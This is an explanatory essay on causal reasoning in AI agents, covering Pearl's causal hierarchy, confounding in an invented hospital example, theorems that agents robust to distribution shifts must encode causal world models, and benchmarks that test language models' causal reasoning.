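# Causal reasoning in AI agents and how to assure their reliability in changing, high-stakes settings

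## Cause, correlation and reliability

Causal reasoning means working out what affects what, and so what an action would change. Doctors do it when they ask whether a drug cured a patient or the patient would have recovered anyway, and engineers do it when they ask whether a code change caused an outage or only came before it. In artificial intelligence, it matters most for agents, which are systems that choose actions to pursue a goal. Robots, self-driving cars and language models with access to software tools are all agents. Each follows a policy, which is a rule, usually learned, for choosing its next action based on what it observes.

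Most learning methods pick up any regularity in the training data that helps predict the right action, whether or not it is causal. *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (da Costa Cunha, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical self-driving car that learned to drive in sunny California and came to associate a blue sky with safe driving. The sky is a spurious cue, meaning a feature that predicted the right action in training but does not cause the outcome that matters. The car may drive well until it meets a different climate. Anyone deciding whether to trust an agent in a hospital or on a road would want to know beforehand whether it relies on such cues, but ordinary test scores from the training climate will not show this.

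### Seeing, doing and imagining

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorted questions about the world into a ladder with three rungs. Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020) match the rungs to seeing, doing and imagining in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*.

An observational question is about how things are associated, such as how likely a patient with a certain symptom is to have a disease. The notation is P(y | x), the probability of y among cases where x is present. An interventional question is about what an action would do, such as whether my headache will go away if I take an aspirin. Pearl writes this as P(y | do(x)), where do(X = x) means that someone sets X to x from outside instead of observing the value it happens to take. A counterfactual question is about what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different. For example,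 if I took an aspirin and my headache went away, would it have gone away without the aspirin?

Bareinboim and colleagues use a dice game to distinguish seeing from doing. A scorekeeper rolls two dice and reports only their sum and difference. The sum carries a lot of information about the difference. For example, if you see that the sum is 2, you know the difference is 0, since both dice must show a one. But if the scorekeeper decides to report a sum of 2 whatever the dice show, the chance of a zero difference is still one in six, because the sum has no effect on the difference.

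The questions also require different evidence. According to Pearl's note *3 layer causal hierarchy*, researchers can answer interventional questions with randomised trials, or by calculation from a suitable causal model (a description of which variables directly affect which others, and how strongly). To answer counterfactual questions, they also need to know the equations that produce each outcome, or at least some properties of those equations.

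Many decisions can be made from observation alone. Kern, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues give the example of hospital discharge in *Algorithms for reliable decision-making need causal reasoning*. Sending a patient home typically does not change the course of the disease, so a good forecast of that course may be enough to make the decision. Relying on observation alone becomes difficult when the action itself affects the outcome, as treatment does.

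### A drug that looks harmful and is not

Take an invented hospital that has a drug for some infection. Half its patients arrive in a severe state. Doctors give the drug to 80% of the severe patients and to 20% of the mild ones. Severe patients survive 60% of the time with the drug and 50% of the time without it, and for mild patients the figures are 95% and 90%. So the drug helps both groups. For 200 patients the records look like this:

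| | Got the drug | of whom survived | Did not get it | of whom survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe (100) | 80 | 48 | 20 | 10 |
| Mild (100) | 20 | 19 | 80 | 72 |
| All (200) | 100 | 67 | 100 | 82 |

The bottom row shows 67% survival with the drug and 82% without it, so anyone who reads only that row will think the drug is killing people. An agent that learned from that row would stop prescribing the drug, and survival across the hospital would drop from 74.5% to 70% (the average of 50% and 90%). Giving the drug to everyone would have raised survival to 77.5% (the average of 60% and 95%).

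The records are correct, but four-fifths of the treated patients are severely ill and four-fifths of the untreated are mildly ill, so the bottom row mostly compares very sick people with less sick people. Severity is a confounder, a common cause of two variables that makes them move together even if neither affects the other. Statisticians call the reversal between the groups and the total Simpson's paradox. Pearl says on his blog, Causal Analysis in Theory and Practice, that he often cites the paradox as proof that human brains use causal rather than statistical calculus.

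The arithmetic shows where seeing and doing part ways:

P(survives | drug) = 0.60 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.2 = 0.67

P(survives | do(drug)) = 0.60 × 0.5 + 0.95 × 0.5 = 0.775

The survival rates are identical in both lines. What differs is the weights: the upper line uses the mix of patients who actually got the drug, and the lower line uses the mix of patients who come through the door. In general, with Z standing for the confounders,

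P(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | x, z) P(z)

which statisticians call adjustment. It is a lovely formula because everything on the right-hand side comes from ordinary records. It has two catches, though. The hospital must have recorded every common cause of treatment and survival. It must also have tried both options in every group: had the doctors given the drug to all severe patients, nobody would know the 50% figure, and no calculation could supply it.

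A causal graph shows the assumptions as a diagram, with a dot for each variable and an arrow from A to B wherever A directly affects B. In the hospital example, arrows run from severity to treatment, from severity to survival, and from treatment to survival. The intervention do(drug) deletes only the arrow from severity to treatment, because the doctor's judgement no longer decides who gets the drug. A randomised trial removes the same arrow in practice by assigning treatment with a coin toss. The missing arrows in a causal graph are the strong claims, because each one rules out a direct effect.

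In hospitals, the difficult confounders are the ones nobody recorded. Da Costa Cunha and colleagues describe experienced doctors who prescribe aggressive treatment when they sense that something is badly wrong. If the doctors don't record that hunch, analysts have no variable to adjust for.

Hidden causes can also make a treatment look better than it is. Bareinboim and colleagues work through a case where 74% of the patients who take a drug survive, against 32% of those who do not. Yet if everyone took it, only 25% would survive, compared with 40% if no one did. The drug helps patients with a natural resistance to the disease and harms everyone else. Doctors prescribe it well because they respond to a symptom that occurs only in resistant patients. An agent that concluded from the survival rates that the drug works, and prescribed it to everyone, would cause many avoidable deaths.

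Even a perfect trial leaves counterfactual questions open. Suppose a severe patient took the drug and died, and her family asks whether she would have lived without it. In the trial, 60% of severe patients survived with the drug and 50% survived without it. Perhaps the drug never harms anyone, and 50% would live either way, 10% are saved by the drug, and 40% die regardless. In that case, she would have died anyway. But perhaps the drug saves 50% and kills 40%, and the remaining 10% live either way. In that case, she would certainly have lived without it. Both possibilities fit the trial results exactly. This matters for investigating accidents, where the question is nearly always about one case.

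Selection can also produce misleading correlations. Suppose two unrelated illnesses each affect one person in ten, and a hospital admits anyone who has either. Among admitted patients with the first illness, one in ten also has the second. Among those without the first, all have the second, because otherwise they would not have been admitted. In the hospital's records, the first illness therefore appears to strongly protect against the second. The illnesses have no common cause; the correlation comes from their common effect, admission, which determined who was included in the data. An agent trained on incident reports, or on conversations that users chose to flag, learns from data selected in a similar way.

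### How far observation can go

More patient data would not have helped the agent that read the bottom row. At a second hospital, severity might play no part and the drug might really cut survival from 82% to 67%. If neither hospital records severity, their records will look the same however many patients they cover, even though the first hospital should give the drug to everyone and the second should give it to no one.

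Bareinboim and colleagues proved that this predicament is the normal one. Under their causal hierarchy theorem, which covers all causal models over a given set of variables, the facts at one rung of the ladder almost never settle every question at the next. If you drew a model at random from any smooth distribution over models, the probability of getting an exception would be zero. The step from seeing to doing has no exceptions, because every model has a rival that produces the same observations but different effects of intervention. Ibeling and Icard (2021), in *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference*, used different mathematics to reach a similar conclusion. They showed that substantive causal inference without assumptions is possible only in a "meager" (in a technical sense, negligibly small) set of models.

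The theorem rules out inferring causes from observations alone. Bareinboim and colleagues say that it is not a general ban on causal inference, and the adjustment formula is a counterexample to any such ban. But causal inference needs an assumption, such as a causal graph, that comes from somewhere other than the data. If the graph is right and the data include every common cause, observations are enough to determine the effect of any intervention. If some common causes are hidden, observations are only sometimes enough. In one of the paper's examples, two models share the same graph and observations, but the probability of a good outcome under the same intervention is 5/8 in one and 1/4 in the other.

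Agents can also get beyond correlation by acting, because trying things and watching the results gives them interventional data. In an interview with Mackenzie (2023), *Judea Pearl, AI, and Causality*, Pearl put reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward) at "level one and three-fourths". He said a chess program trained this way learns what its own moves do, but can infer nothing from this about a move it has never tried or about two actions combined.

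The theorem does not necessarily confine language models to the bottom rung, even though they learn by predicting text, which looks like pure observation. Much of that text describes experiments, and *Causal Parrots* (Zečević, Willig and colleagues, 2023) calls this a loophole. A program could try to discover from thousands of measurements that altitude affects temperature, or it could read this in an encyclopedia. In the second case, the training data already contains the causal assumption that the theorem requires. Pearl made the same concession to Mackenzie, saying he had to reconsider his earlier proof because he had not allowed for text that itself contains causal information.

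*Better Think Thrice* (2026) attributes language models' trouble with counterfactual questions to training only on factual, observational data, but this description of the data seems wrong. *Active Causal Experimentalist (ACE)* (2026) points out that scientific writing is full of statements about what happens to one variable when somebody sets another, and that clinical trials and debugging logs provide the same kind of information. *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2023) observes that reading a scientific paper, rather than writing it, does not turn its results into observational data.

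It is harder to settle what a model learns from such text. Zečević and colleagues think it only repeats causal facts, along with whatever causal falsehoods the text contained. Pearl held a similar view in 2023. He said ChatGPT could eventually be coaxed through his puzzle about a firing squad but would have to start from scratch on a problem about inoculations with the same structure. He was judging the systems of the time, and the evidence from Lampinen and colleagues already counted against the general claim. They trained a network purely to imitate an expert's recorded experiments on systems of five variables, then let it experiment on systems containing a causal link that never occurred in training. It found the link and used it, earning close to the best possible reward. They caution that real causal structures are far messier and that active learning generally works better. In *Words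 as Difference Makers*, Pietsch (2026) goes further and argues that training on varied text works much like the experimental method, since the model meets the same words in many contexts and learns which differences matter. This is a philosophical argument about how learning works, so it doesn't show what any particular model has learned.

For the hospital, the important distinction is between general and local knowledge. A language model trained on thousands of medical papers may well infer that sicker patients get more treatment and treat the bottom row as unreliable. But its training data cannot include this month's survival rates on this ward. For those it depends on the ward's own records, where the theorem applies in full.

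### Two ways for the world to change

A distribution shift is any difference between the conditions in which a system is trained or tested and those in which it is used. Three things could change at the hospital: how ill arriving patients are, P(severity); how doctors prescribe, P(drug | severity); and how patients fare, P(survival | drug, severity).

Suppose the hospital starts taking transfers, and 80% of its patients are now severe cases. The drug works as before, so this is an input shift, a change in the mix of cases but not in how causes work. If the hospital treats everyone, survival falls from 77.5% to 67%, which will look alarming on a dashboard. Treating everyone is still the right policy, because survival would be only 58% if no one were treated.

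If the mix of patients is the original one but a resistant strain spreads, severe patients get the drug's side effects without its benefit, and only 40% of those who take it survive. This is a mechanism shift, meaning that a cause-and-effect relation has changed. Treating everyone now gives 67.5% survival, almost the same figure on the dashboard, but this time the policy is wrong, because treating only the mild patients would give 72.5%. The five-point difference is the policy's regret, which is how much worse it does than the best possible policy in the same conditions. A check on incoming patients would detect the transfers but not the resistant strain.

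Doctors' prescribing is also a mechanism that shapes the data. If doctors began to prescribe by coin toss, records for the same patients and the same drug would show 77.5% survival with treatment and 70% without. A triage program that had learned to treat "on the drug" as a bad sign would then have the relationship backwards, but it would still be true that the drug raises survival by ten percentage points for severe patients and five for mild ones. This is the basic reason to want causal knowledge in an agent. *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) models shifts as interventions on the process that generates the data and proves theorems about which agents can adapt to them. Richens and Everitt note that some changes fit this description badly, including selection bias and the introduction of new variables.

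### Reliability, safety and assurance

Kern and colleagues use "reliable" for systems that "perform safely and robustly under deployment conditions". It helps to separate reliability from safety. Reliability is how dependably a system does what its specification requires, over a stated period and within its operating conditions, which are the circumstances it is approved for. Safety is the absence of unacceptable risk of harm. An agent that withholds the drug from every patient, exactly as specified, is perfectly reliable, but patients die as a result. An agent that refers half its cases to a doctor may be safe but of little use. A system may also be safe without anyone being able to show it. Assurance is justified confidence that a system has such properties, based on evidence that somebody else can check. Engineers usually present that evidence in a structured argument called an assurance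 case.

A setting is dynamic when the conditions of use keep changing. This makes assurance harder because evidence goes out of date. An accurate trial from before the resistant strain appeared no longer describes the current ward. The agent's own actions can also make new evidence less useful. Once it treats everyone, the records contain no new untreated patients, so the hospital can no longer compare treated and untreated patients to see whether the drug still works.

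A setting is high-stakes when errors lead to death, poor health, loss of legal rights or large financial losses. Tolerable failure rates are then very low, and showing that a rate is that low takes a lot of evidence. Randomised data are the best evidence, but Kern and colleagues note that they are rare in such settings because randomising is often impractical or unethical. Developers therefore fall back on records of past decisions, which are confounded. Kern and colleagues would treat unverifiable causal assumptions as a "red flag" against deployment in these settings, but they accept that a model without a causal basis may do fine as a heuristic for music recommendations.

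The two difficulties make each other worse. When a ward keeps changing, the hospital constantly needs fresh evidence. The most direct way to get it would be to withhold the drug from some severely ill patients at random, but a hospital that believes the drug works will be very reluctant to do that.

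## When an agent needs a causal model to cope with change

When a resistant strain reached the invented hospital, treating everyone stopped being the best policy. An agent could have switched to treating only the mild cases before anyone died, but only if it knew how resistance changes the drug's effect on severe patients. A more general claim is that an agent which copes with enough different changes must know what causes what around it. Conant and Ashby made an early version of this claim in the title of their 1970 paper, "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". But Richens and Everitt point out that Conant and Ashby proved something much weaker, which even a regulator that always does the same thing can satisfy. Sharper theorems published since 2024 help to decide whether a particular deployment needs causal knowledge.

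### One decision in a shifted world

Richens and Everitt study an agent making a single decision in a world modelled as a set of variables joined by a causal graph. The agent observes some of the variables, chooses an action and receives a utility, a score that depends on the action and on some of the variables. For example, a doctor sorting patients by risk sees a patient's signs and medical history, assigns a risk group, and receives a higher utility if the group fits the disease.

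The shifts in the theorems are local interventions, which change one variable by a fixed rule that doesn't depend on any other variable. For example, a local intervention might set a room's temperature to 20 degrees, add two degrees to what it would have been, or swap the values of a yes-or-no variable. A mixture applies one of several such rules at random, with stated probabilities. Anyone can describe these shifts without knowing which variables affect which, so the proof doesn't assume the causal graph it is meant to recover. Mixtures can still produce any distribution over the variables.

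Before it acts, the agent learns which shift has occurred, and it may use a different policy for each one. It gets no chance to retrain. It satisfies a regret bound δ if, for every shift σ,

expected utility of its policy under σ ≥ expected utility of the best policy under σ − δ

When δ is zero, the agent always acts as well as possible. Richens and Everitt prove that an outsider who knows this agent's policy for every mixture of local interventions can work out the causal graph of everything upstream of the utility, with all the probabilities. If δ is small but not zero, the outsider gets an approximate causal model, which may lack weak causal links and has errors that grow in proportion to δ. They also prove the converse, that anyone with a correct causal model can calculate the best policy under any of these shifts, and that small errors in the model add only a little regret. The causal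 information is therefore both necessary and sufficient for coping with all the shifts.

The recovered model is surprisingly detailed, given that the agent only picks an action. It even includes causal relations between variables that the agent never observes.

### Reading causes off an agent's choices

The proof works by finding the point at which the agent's decision changes. *Causal Discovery via Adaptive Agents in Multi-Agent and Sequential Decision Tasks* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) gives a small example, which we can restate in hospital terms. An agent sends each new patient either to the ordinary ward or to isolation. It scores 1 for sending an ordinary infection to the ordinary ward or a resistant one to isolation, and 0 otherwise. It has no test results. If the hospital uses antibiotics sparingly, 70% of infections are ordinary, and if it uses them heavily, only 10% are. You don't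 know these figures, but you may ask the agent what it would do under any shift you describe.

The agent chooses the ordinary ward when told that managers have ordered sparing use, and isolation when told that every infection is now resistant. Suppose it is instead told of a mixture, with sparing use at probability q and universal resistance at probability 1 − q. The ordinary ward is then the right choice with probability 0.7q, and isolation with probability 1 − 0.7q. These are equal at q = 5/7, so an agent that always acts optimally switches from isolation to the ordinary ward as q rises past 5/7.

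All you see is the switch at 5/7. But you know that the two options must be equally good at that point, so if p is the unknown share of ordinary infections,

p × 5/7 = 1/2, which gives p = 0.7

We can do the same for heavy use by mixing it with a shift that makes every infection ordinary. The agent switches at q = 5/9, so 90% of infections under heavy use are resistant. The share of ordinary infections is therefore 70% under sparing use and 10% under heavy use. Only antibiotic use differed, so it must affect the type of infection. In a bigger graph, the procedure starts with the variables that directly affect the utility and works upstream.

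Regret makes the estimate of p less precise. An agent with regret of up to 0.05 can switch anywhere between q = 0.68 and q = 0.75, so your estimate of p will fall between 0.67 and 0.74. If heavy use had only lowered the share of ordinary infections from 70% to 68%, you could not have detected the effect.

If a robust policy contains causal information, no training method can produce one unless its data and assumptions are enough to determine that information. Richens and Everitt take a classifier that predicts a label, such as a disease, from features, such as symptoms. To stay accurate under all known shifts in either, it must in effect encode which one causes the other. Records from the original setting alone can't determine this, but unlabelled data from a shifted setting could help. If a change in how common the disease is also changes the symptoms, that is evidence that the disease causes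 the symptoms.

### What the proof takes for granted

The agent has to cope with shifts in every variable and with all mixtures of those shifts. Real agents face fewer shifts, and Richens and Everitt expect that an agent robust to a smaller set would still have some causal knowledge, though it would be less complete. That is a reasonable guess, but they don't prove it.

Someone also has to tell the agent about each shift. An Alignment Forum post, *Summary of Robust Agents Learn Causal World Model*, objects that this is unnatural, since real agents find out about changes through senses that are themselves part of the world. Richens and Everitt reply convincingly that causal knowledge is still necessary, because an agent that copes without being told about a shift could also cope after being told, by ignoring the message. The objection has more force against the claim that causal knowledge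 is sufficient, because even a perfect causal model is enough to find the best policy only if the agent knows which shift has happened.

An agent needs a causal model only if the best action also depends on the state of the world. If one action is best in every case, an agent can be perfectly robust by always taking it, without knowing anything about the world.

The theorems hold for "almost all" environments, and the exceptions require an exact numerical coincidence. For example, one variable might affect the spread of another but not its average, when only the average matters for the decision. Such coincidences almost never arise by chance, but engineers sometimes create them on purpose. A perfect thermostat keeps a room at the same temperature in any weather, so an agent whose goal depends only on the room's temperature doesn't need to know about the weather.

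The most restrictive assumption is that the agent's action doesn't change anything in the world that affects its score. Sorting patients by risk can satisfy this assumption, but prescribing a drug does not. *Eliciting Causal Knowledge from Agents* (Ceriscioli, 2026) says the assumption limits the results to "a very limited set of decision tasks".

### When the agent's action changes the world

Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025) prove in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* that the result holds without this assumption. They use "mediation" to mean that an action affects the outcome through the environment. In one of their examples, an agent controls a lawn sprinkler and knows the month, which affects the chance of rain. Rain and the sprinkler both make the grass wet, and the agent gains utility for wet grass but loses some for using water. To do well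 under every shift, it needs to know how the month affects rain and how rain affects the grass.

The proof in their earlier workshop paper replaces the dropped assumption with others. The agent must be optimal, not merely good, and the outsider must know all the variables, the utility function, and the direct effects of the agent's action, with their probabilities. In the sprinkler case, this means knowing beforehand how likely the grass is to get wet with and without the sprinkler. In the hospital, it would mean knowing the survival rates with and without the drug, which are what a resistant strain changes. So this version of the proof recovers the causal structure around the action, but it can't show that a prescribing agent has learned what its drug does.

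The workshop paper also extends the method to agents that make many decisions in a row. In one of its examples, an agent irrigates a farm. The soil is already saturated in the rainy season, so anyone who questions the agent about two consecutive rainy days will conclude that irrigation has no effect on soil moisture, which is false in the dry season. To recover the full causal model, you would have to repeat the procedure across the year or treat the date as another variable.

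Auditing real agents with this method takes too much computation for all but small problems, because the number of calculations grows exponentially with the number of variables.

### New tasks in a world that stays the same

People naturally take an agent's ability to do many different things as a sign that it understands its surroundings. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) shows how far this inference is justified. In the paper, the environment is a set of states, and each action moves it from one state to another with some probability. The agent sees the full state, and the probabilities never change. A world model is an estimate of those probabilities.

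Goals are sequences of sub-goals, and the length of the sequence is the goal's depth. An agent has failure rate δ at depth n if, for every goal up to that depth, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. From such an agent's choices, an outsider can estimate the probability p of any transition with an error of at most

√( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The estimate again comes from the point where the agent switches goals. Suppose a robot can press a reset button that restarts a machine with unknown probability p. It has a choice of two goals. It can raise its left arm and then try to get at most k restarts in 50 presses, or raise its right arm and then try to get more than k. The arm it raises shows which goal it treats as easier. If it switches arms at around k = 25 as k varies, then p must be about one half. Each press counts as two sub-goals, one for pressing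 the button and one for the result, and the choice of arm adds one more, so these goals have depth 101.

If an agent has a failure rate of 0.1 at that depth and p is 0.5, the formula gives an error of at most about 0.07, so you can estimate p fairly accurately from the agent's choices. Now suppose each press also has a 0.001 chance of burning out the motor, which someone then has to replace. The error bound for this transition is about 0.005, almost five times its probability. The motor will most likely survive 50 presses, so an optimal agent would make the same choices in this game whether the true probability were zero, 0.001 or 0.01. To guarantee an error of at most half the true value, you would need an agent that keeps the same failure rate on goals nearly 9,000 steps deep.

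A competent agent may therefore not know about transitions that are rare and harmful. It may know more than the theorem guarantees, but its success on ordinary goals is no evidence that it does. The theorem also measures success only by whether the agent reached its goal, so a fatal failure counts the same as a trivial one. And it assumes that every state of the environment can be reached from every other, which rules out permanent harm. An evaluation meant to cover rare disasters has to test for them directly or give them a large weight in the score.

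Richens and colleagues trained agents in random environments with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's main condition, but a simplified version of the procedure still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error. This is encouraging for common transitions, but a low average gives little assurance about rare ones.

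They also found that agents pursuing only immediate outcomes need no world model. They constructed one that is optimal whatever the transition probabilities are, so nobody could learn anything about those probabilities from watching it.

### Agents that act at random or see only part of the world

The theorem of Richens and colleagues covers agents that always make the same choice in the same situation and see everything relevant. Language models usually pick their outputs partly at random, and few agents outside board games see everything relevant. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both restrictions but requires the failure rate to be below one half. An agent that succeeds half as often as the best one could choose between the two goals by tossing a coin, and its choices would reveal nothing about a world model.

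The guaranteed error is also larger. For the same failure rate and depth, Cifuentes's formula gives about 0.12 for the transition of probability 0.5. For the transition of probability 0.001 it gives almost 0.04, more than 35 times the probability itself. Randomness therefore weakens the guarantee only slightly for common events, but it makes the already weak guarantee for rare events practically useless.

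The extension to partial observation is weaker than it sounds. Cifuentes explains that it holds even if all states look identical to the agent, because the goals in the proof refer to the real states and there is no time limit, so after its first move the agent can succeed by wandering at random. It only needs to know which of the two goals is more likely to come true. If the goals referred to observations instead, an agent could be optimal without knowing the underlying world, and a penalty for taking too long might also invalidate the result. Cifuentes also shows that much simpler goals are enough, each offering a choice between just two sequences, so even fairly narrow agents must contain this kind of model.

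*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) relaxes the requirement that an agent be competent at every goal. An agent with low average regret across a range of tasks must have a world model. If it sees only part of the world, it must also have a memory that works like a set of beliefs about the rest. Average regret is closer to how people evaluate agents, since a benchmark score is an average.

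### Why a changed world demands more

An agent can have a perfect world model, in Richens and colleagues' sense, and still lack the causal knowledge it needs after a change. Suppose a robot runs a boiler. After it turns on the burner, the pressure and the gauge reading are both high 90% of the time and both low the other 10%. This is all the robot needs to know to plan for any goal involving the pressure or the gauge, as long as the boiler doesn't change.

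Then a technician tells the robot that the gauge is stuck on low. If pressure drives the gauge, the pressure will still be high 90% of the time after the robot turns on the burner. If the gauge drove the pressure, the pressure would now be low, and a robot that believes this will keep the burner on. People know at once that pressure drives the gauge, but the 90% figure is consistent with both possibilities, and the robot never needed to tell them apart before the gauge got stuck.

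Richens and colleagues illustrate this with two abstract variables, X and Y, that change in the same time step. They conclude that coping with a changed environment requires strictly more knowledge than handling new tasks in an unchanged one. A world model contains some causal information, since it gives the effects of the agent's own actions, but they leave open how much causal knowledge a general agent must have. An evaluator can therefore treat success on a thousand different tasks in one stable test environment as good evidence that the agent knows how that environment behaves, but as very little evidence of what the agent will do when a sensor breaks.

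### What the theorems leave open

These results show that an outsider could extract causal information from an agent's policy by querying it enough times, not that the agent contains an explicit model. A table listing the best action for every possible shift would satisfy Richens and Everitt's theorem, though no part of the table is a causal graph. The Alignment Forum post therefore calls "world model" a misleading name, and Richens and colleagues say that their proof doesn't show that an agent uses its model to plan. This distinction matters a lot if you hope to find the model and inspect it, but less if you only care how the agent behaves under the shifts in the theorem.

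Evidence that an agent has an explicit model has to come from examining the agent's internals. Richens and Everitt cite a 2022 experiment by Li and colleagues on a network trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. The network had an internal representation of the board. When the researchers altered this representation, the predicted moves changed to match, even for positions unlike any in training.

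The theorems also don't show that agents now in use have causal models, because they apply only to agents that are robust in the required sense. Since the theorems assume robustness, it would be circular to use them to infer that an agent has a causal model and then cite that model as evidence that the agent is robust. Richens and Everitt tested their method on simulated decisions with two hidden variables, which are much simpler than decisions in a hospital.

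Not every deployment needs an agent with causal knowledge. The theorems apply when the agent must act well immediately after a change. If mistakes do little harm and feedback is quick, the agent can relearn instead. If only three shifts are likely, the designers can work out a policy for each one beforehand. The designers need causal knowledge to do this, but the agent only needs to know which policy to use.

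### Planning with an explicit model of possible shifts

Designers can also build a causal model into the agent explicitly instead of relying on training to produce one. *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2026) builds on the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a standard framework for planning with incomplete information. An agent in a POMDP can't see the full state of the world, so it keeps a probability for each possible state and updates these probabilities after every observation. In a causal POMDP, the state consists of separate variables, each with its own rule for how it changes and which other variables affect it. A shift is an intervention that changes one or more of these rules.

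One example is a delivery rover that learned its policy in a city with mild weather and then moves somewhere with different friction and visibility. If the rover knows what has changed, it replaces the affected rules and then plans as usual. If it doesn't know, it assigns a probability to each combination of state and shift and updates these probabilities together. Suppose the rover's wheels slip on 10% of turns on normal ground and 60% on ice, and it starts by giving the two surfaces equal probability. After one slip, the probability of ice is 86%. After two in a row, it is 97%, and the rover should already be driving differently.

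Ceriscioli and Mohan prove that their setting keeps the mathematical structure that makes POMDPs manageable, even though uncertainty about the rules of the environment can destroy it. For a fixed number of steps ahead, the value of the best plan is still a piecewise linear and convex function of the agent's probabilities, meaning that its graph is made of flat pieces that together curve upwards. Standard planning algorithms rely on this shape, but they can still be slow when there are many variables. The paper contains no experiments.

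The agent also needs a correct initial causal model and a set of possible shifts that includes the real one. If the designers leave ice out of that set, the rover can't infer it, however often it slips. The update assumes that a shift happens once and then lasts, which suits a rover that has moved to a new city better than a ward where conditions change every month. The agent also can't tell some shifts apart. For example, if a fair coin starts landing heads three times in four, more than one change to the coin could explain it.

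### Deciding whether a deployment needs causal knowledge

Start by listing the shifts that you expect in the agent's working life, including changes in how other people behave. For each one, work out whether the best action would change, given what the agent can observe. The answer depends on the agent's job as well as on the shift, as three changes at the invented hospital show:

| Shift | Agent's job | Best action before | Best action after |
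|---|---|---|---|
| Transfers bring in sicker patients | Prescribe the drug | Treat everyone | Treat everyone |
| A resistant strain spreads | Prescribe the drug | Treat everyone | Treat only mild cases |
| Doctors start prescribing by coin toss | Flag the group at higher risk, without seeing severity | Flag patients on the drug | Flag patients not on it |

The agent needs no causal knowledge to handle the transfers, because a fixed rule stays correct. It does need causal knowledge for the other two shifts, unless the designers have prepared a policy for each. The coin toss is easy to miss because neither the patients nor the drug has changed. To respond correctly, the agent has to know that severity used to determine who got the drug.

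The agent also needs to know that the shift has happened, either because someone tells it or because it can detect the shift from what it observes. Hospital managers would presumably announce a new prescribing rule, but a resistant strain would arrive without notice. Suppose the agent can't tell whether the strain has arrived. If it treats everyone and the strain is present, survival is five percentage points lower than it could be. The loss is the same if it treats only mild cases and the strain is absent. Tossing a coin to decide whether to treat each severe patient loses two and a half points either way. A better causal model would not reduce these losses, but a lab test for the strain on admission would. If the first sign of the strain is a rise in deaths, the agent will learn of it too late to help the patients who died.

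## Testing a language model on causal questions

The theorems describe the knowledge a robust agent must have, but they don't show whether a particular language model has it. The easiest way to find out is a written test. In some tests, the model must give the likely cause or effect of an everyday event, which mostly measures knowledge of the world. In others, it must work out what follows from a full statement of the relevant facts, or estimate the size of an effect from a data file. In a few, it must write an essay answering an open what-if question, which is then graded. A model can do well on any of these tests without much causal reasoning, and ruling that out is the hard part of designing one.

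### Remembered facts

*Causality for Large Language Models* (2024) reports that Zečević and colleagues tested language models on 20 common-sense questions with chains of three to ten variables. They called the models "causal parrots" because they think the models only repeat causal facts. Questions about familiar things can't show whether a model does more than that, because it may remember the answers.

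Models have also memorised some of the tests. *Realizing LLMs' Causal Potential Requires Science-Grounded, Novel Benchmarks* (2025) reports this for popular causal graphs, including those in the BNLearn collection, and recommends building tests from papers published after a model was trained.

In *Unveiling Causal Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Chi, Li and colleagues (2025) built a similar test, CausalProbe-2024, from BBC and Guardian articles. The articles were published between January and April 2024, too late to be in the training data of the models they studied. Claude 3 Opus, one of the best models of the time, scored 99.1% on COPA, a common-sense test based on text from before 2011, but 69.2% on the hard version of CausalProbe-2024. Chi and colleagues conclude that the models mostly retrieve causal knowledge and can't work out new cases.

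The drop is weaker evidence than it looks. GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote the questions, with made-up cause-and-effect pairs as wrong options, so the new test may be harder or have mistakes in its answer key. Scores also don't fall steadily as the material gets newer. Claude scored 93.3% on CausalNet, a recent set of questions generated by ChatGPT, and 86.1% on e-CARE, whose source text dates from before 2020.

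Tests built from recent material also become less useful as newer models train on that material. Models released in 2026 have very probably trained on news from early 2024, so researchers could no longer use a high score from one of them to answer Chi and colleagues' question.

A cleaner test keeps the data fixed and changes only a name. In *Ice Cream Doesn't Cause Drowning*, Du, Chen and colleagues (2025) invented data about a drink and people's health. They called the drink either HealthPlus or UltraSugar, and under each name they showed models one dataset in which it was beneficial and one in which it was harmful. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash called HealthPlus beneficial and UltraSugar harmful regardless of the data. Claude 3.5 Sonnet called the drink beneficial every time, regardless of the name or the data.

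Each of the three models was right in two of the four cases. If Du and colleagues had used only the cases where the name matched the data, GPT-4o and Gemini would have scored perfectly. These models are now old, so the result is weak evidence about current ones, but the design is easy to copy.

### Inference from stated facts

Another way to get around memory is to put everything the model needs into the question. CLadder, a test from 2023, does this with symbolic questions generated from causal graphs and equations, so that the answers are known, as Chi and colleagues describe. A question might give the invented hospital's full table, state that severity affects both treatment and survival, and ask whether the drug raises survival. A model that compares only the totals will get it wrong.

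Newer models seem to be much better at such questions. According to *Better Think Thrice*, models scored close to chance on CounterBench, a similar test of formal counterfactual questions, when it came out in 2025. In *The Illusion of What If*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) gave it to six leading models, which scored between 77% and 86%. CounterBench was already public by then, so some of this gain may also come from memorization.

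Corr2Cause tests whether language models can infer causes from correlations. To build it, Jin, Liu and colleagues (*Can Large Language Models Infer Causation from Correlation?*, 2023) listed the distinct causal graphs with two to six variables, worked out which correlations each would produce, and turned the results into more than 200,000 questions. A conclusion counts as valid only if it holds in every graph that fits the correlations given. Assume there are no hidden variables. If A and B each correlate with C but are independent of each other, only one graph fits, with A and B both causing C, so "A directly causes C" is valid. If all three correlate, but A and C are independent once you know B, then A might cause B or B might cause A, so "A directly causes B" is not valid.

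Jin and colleagues tested 17 models and scored them by F1, which combines the share of a model's "valid" labels that are correct with the share of valid conclusions it identifies. GPT-4 scored 29.1, against 20.4 for random guessing. A better baseline is labeling every conclusion "valid", as one version of GPT-3 did, which scores 26.4, less than three points below GPT-4. Accuracy would have been even more misleading, because a model that labels every conclusion "not valid" is right 84.8% of the time.

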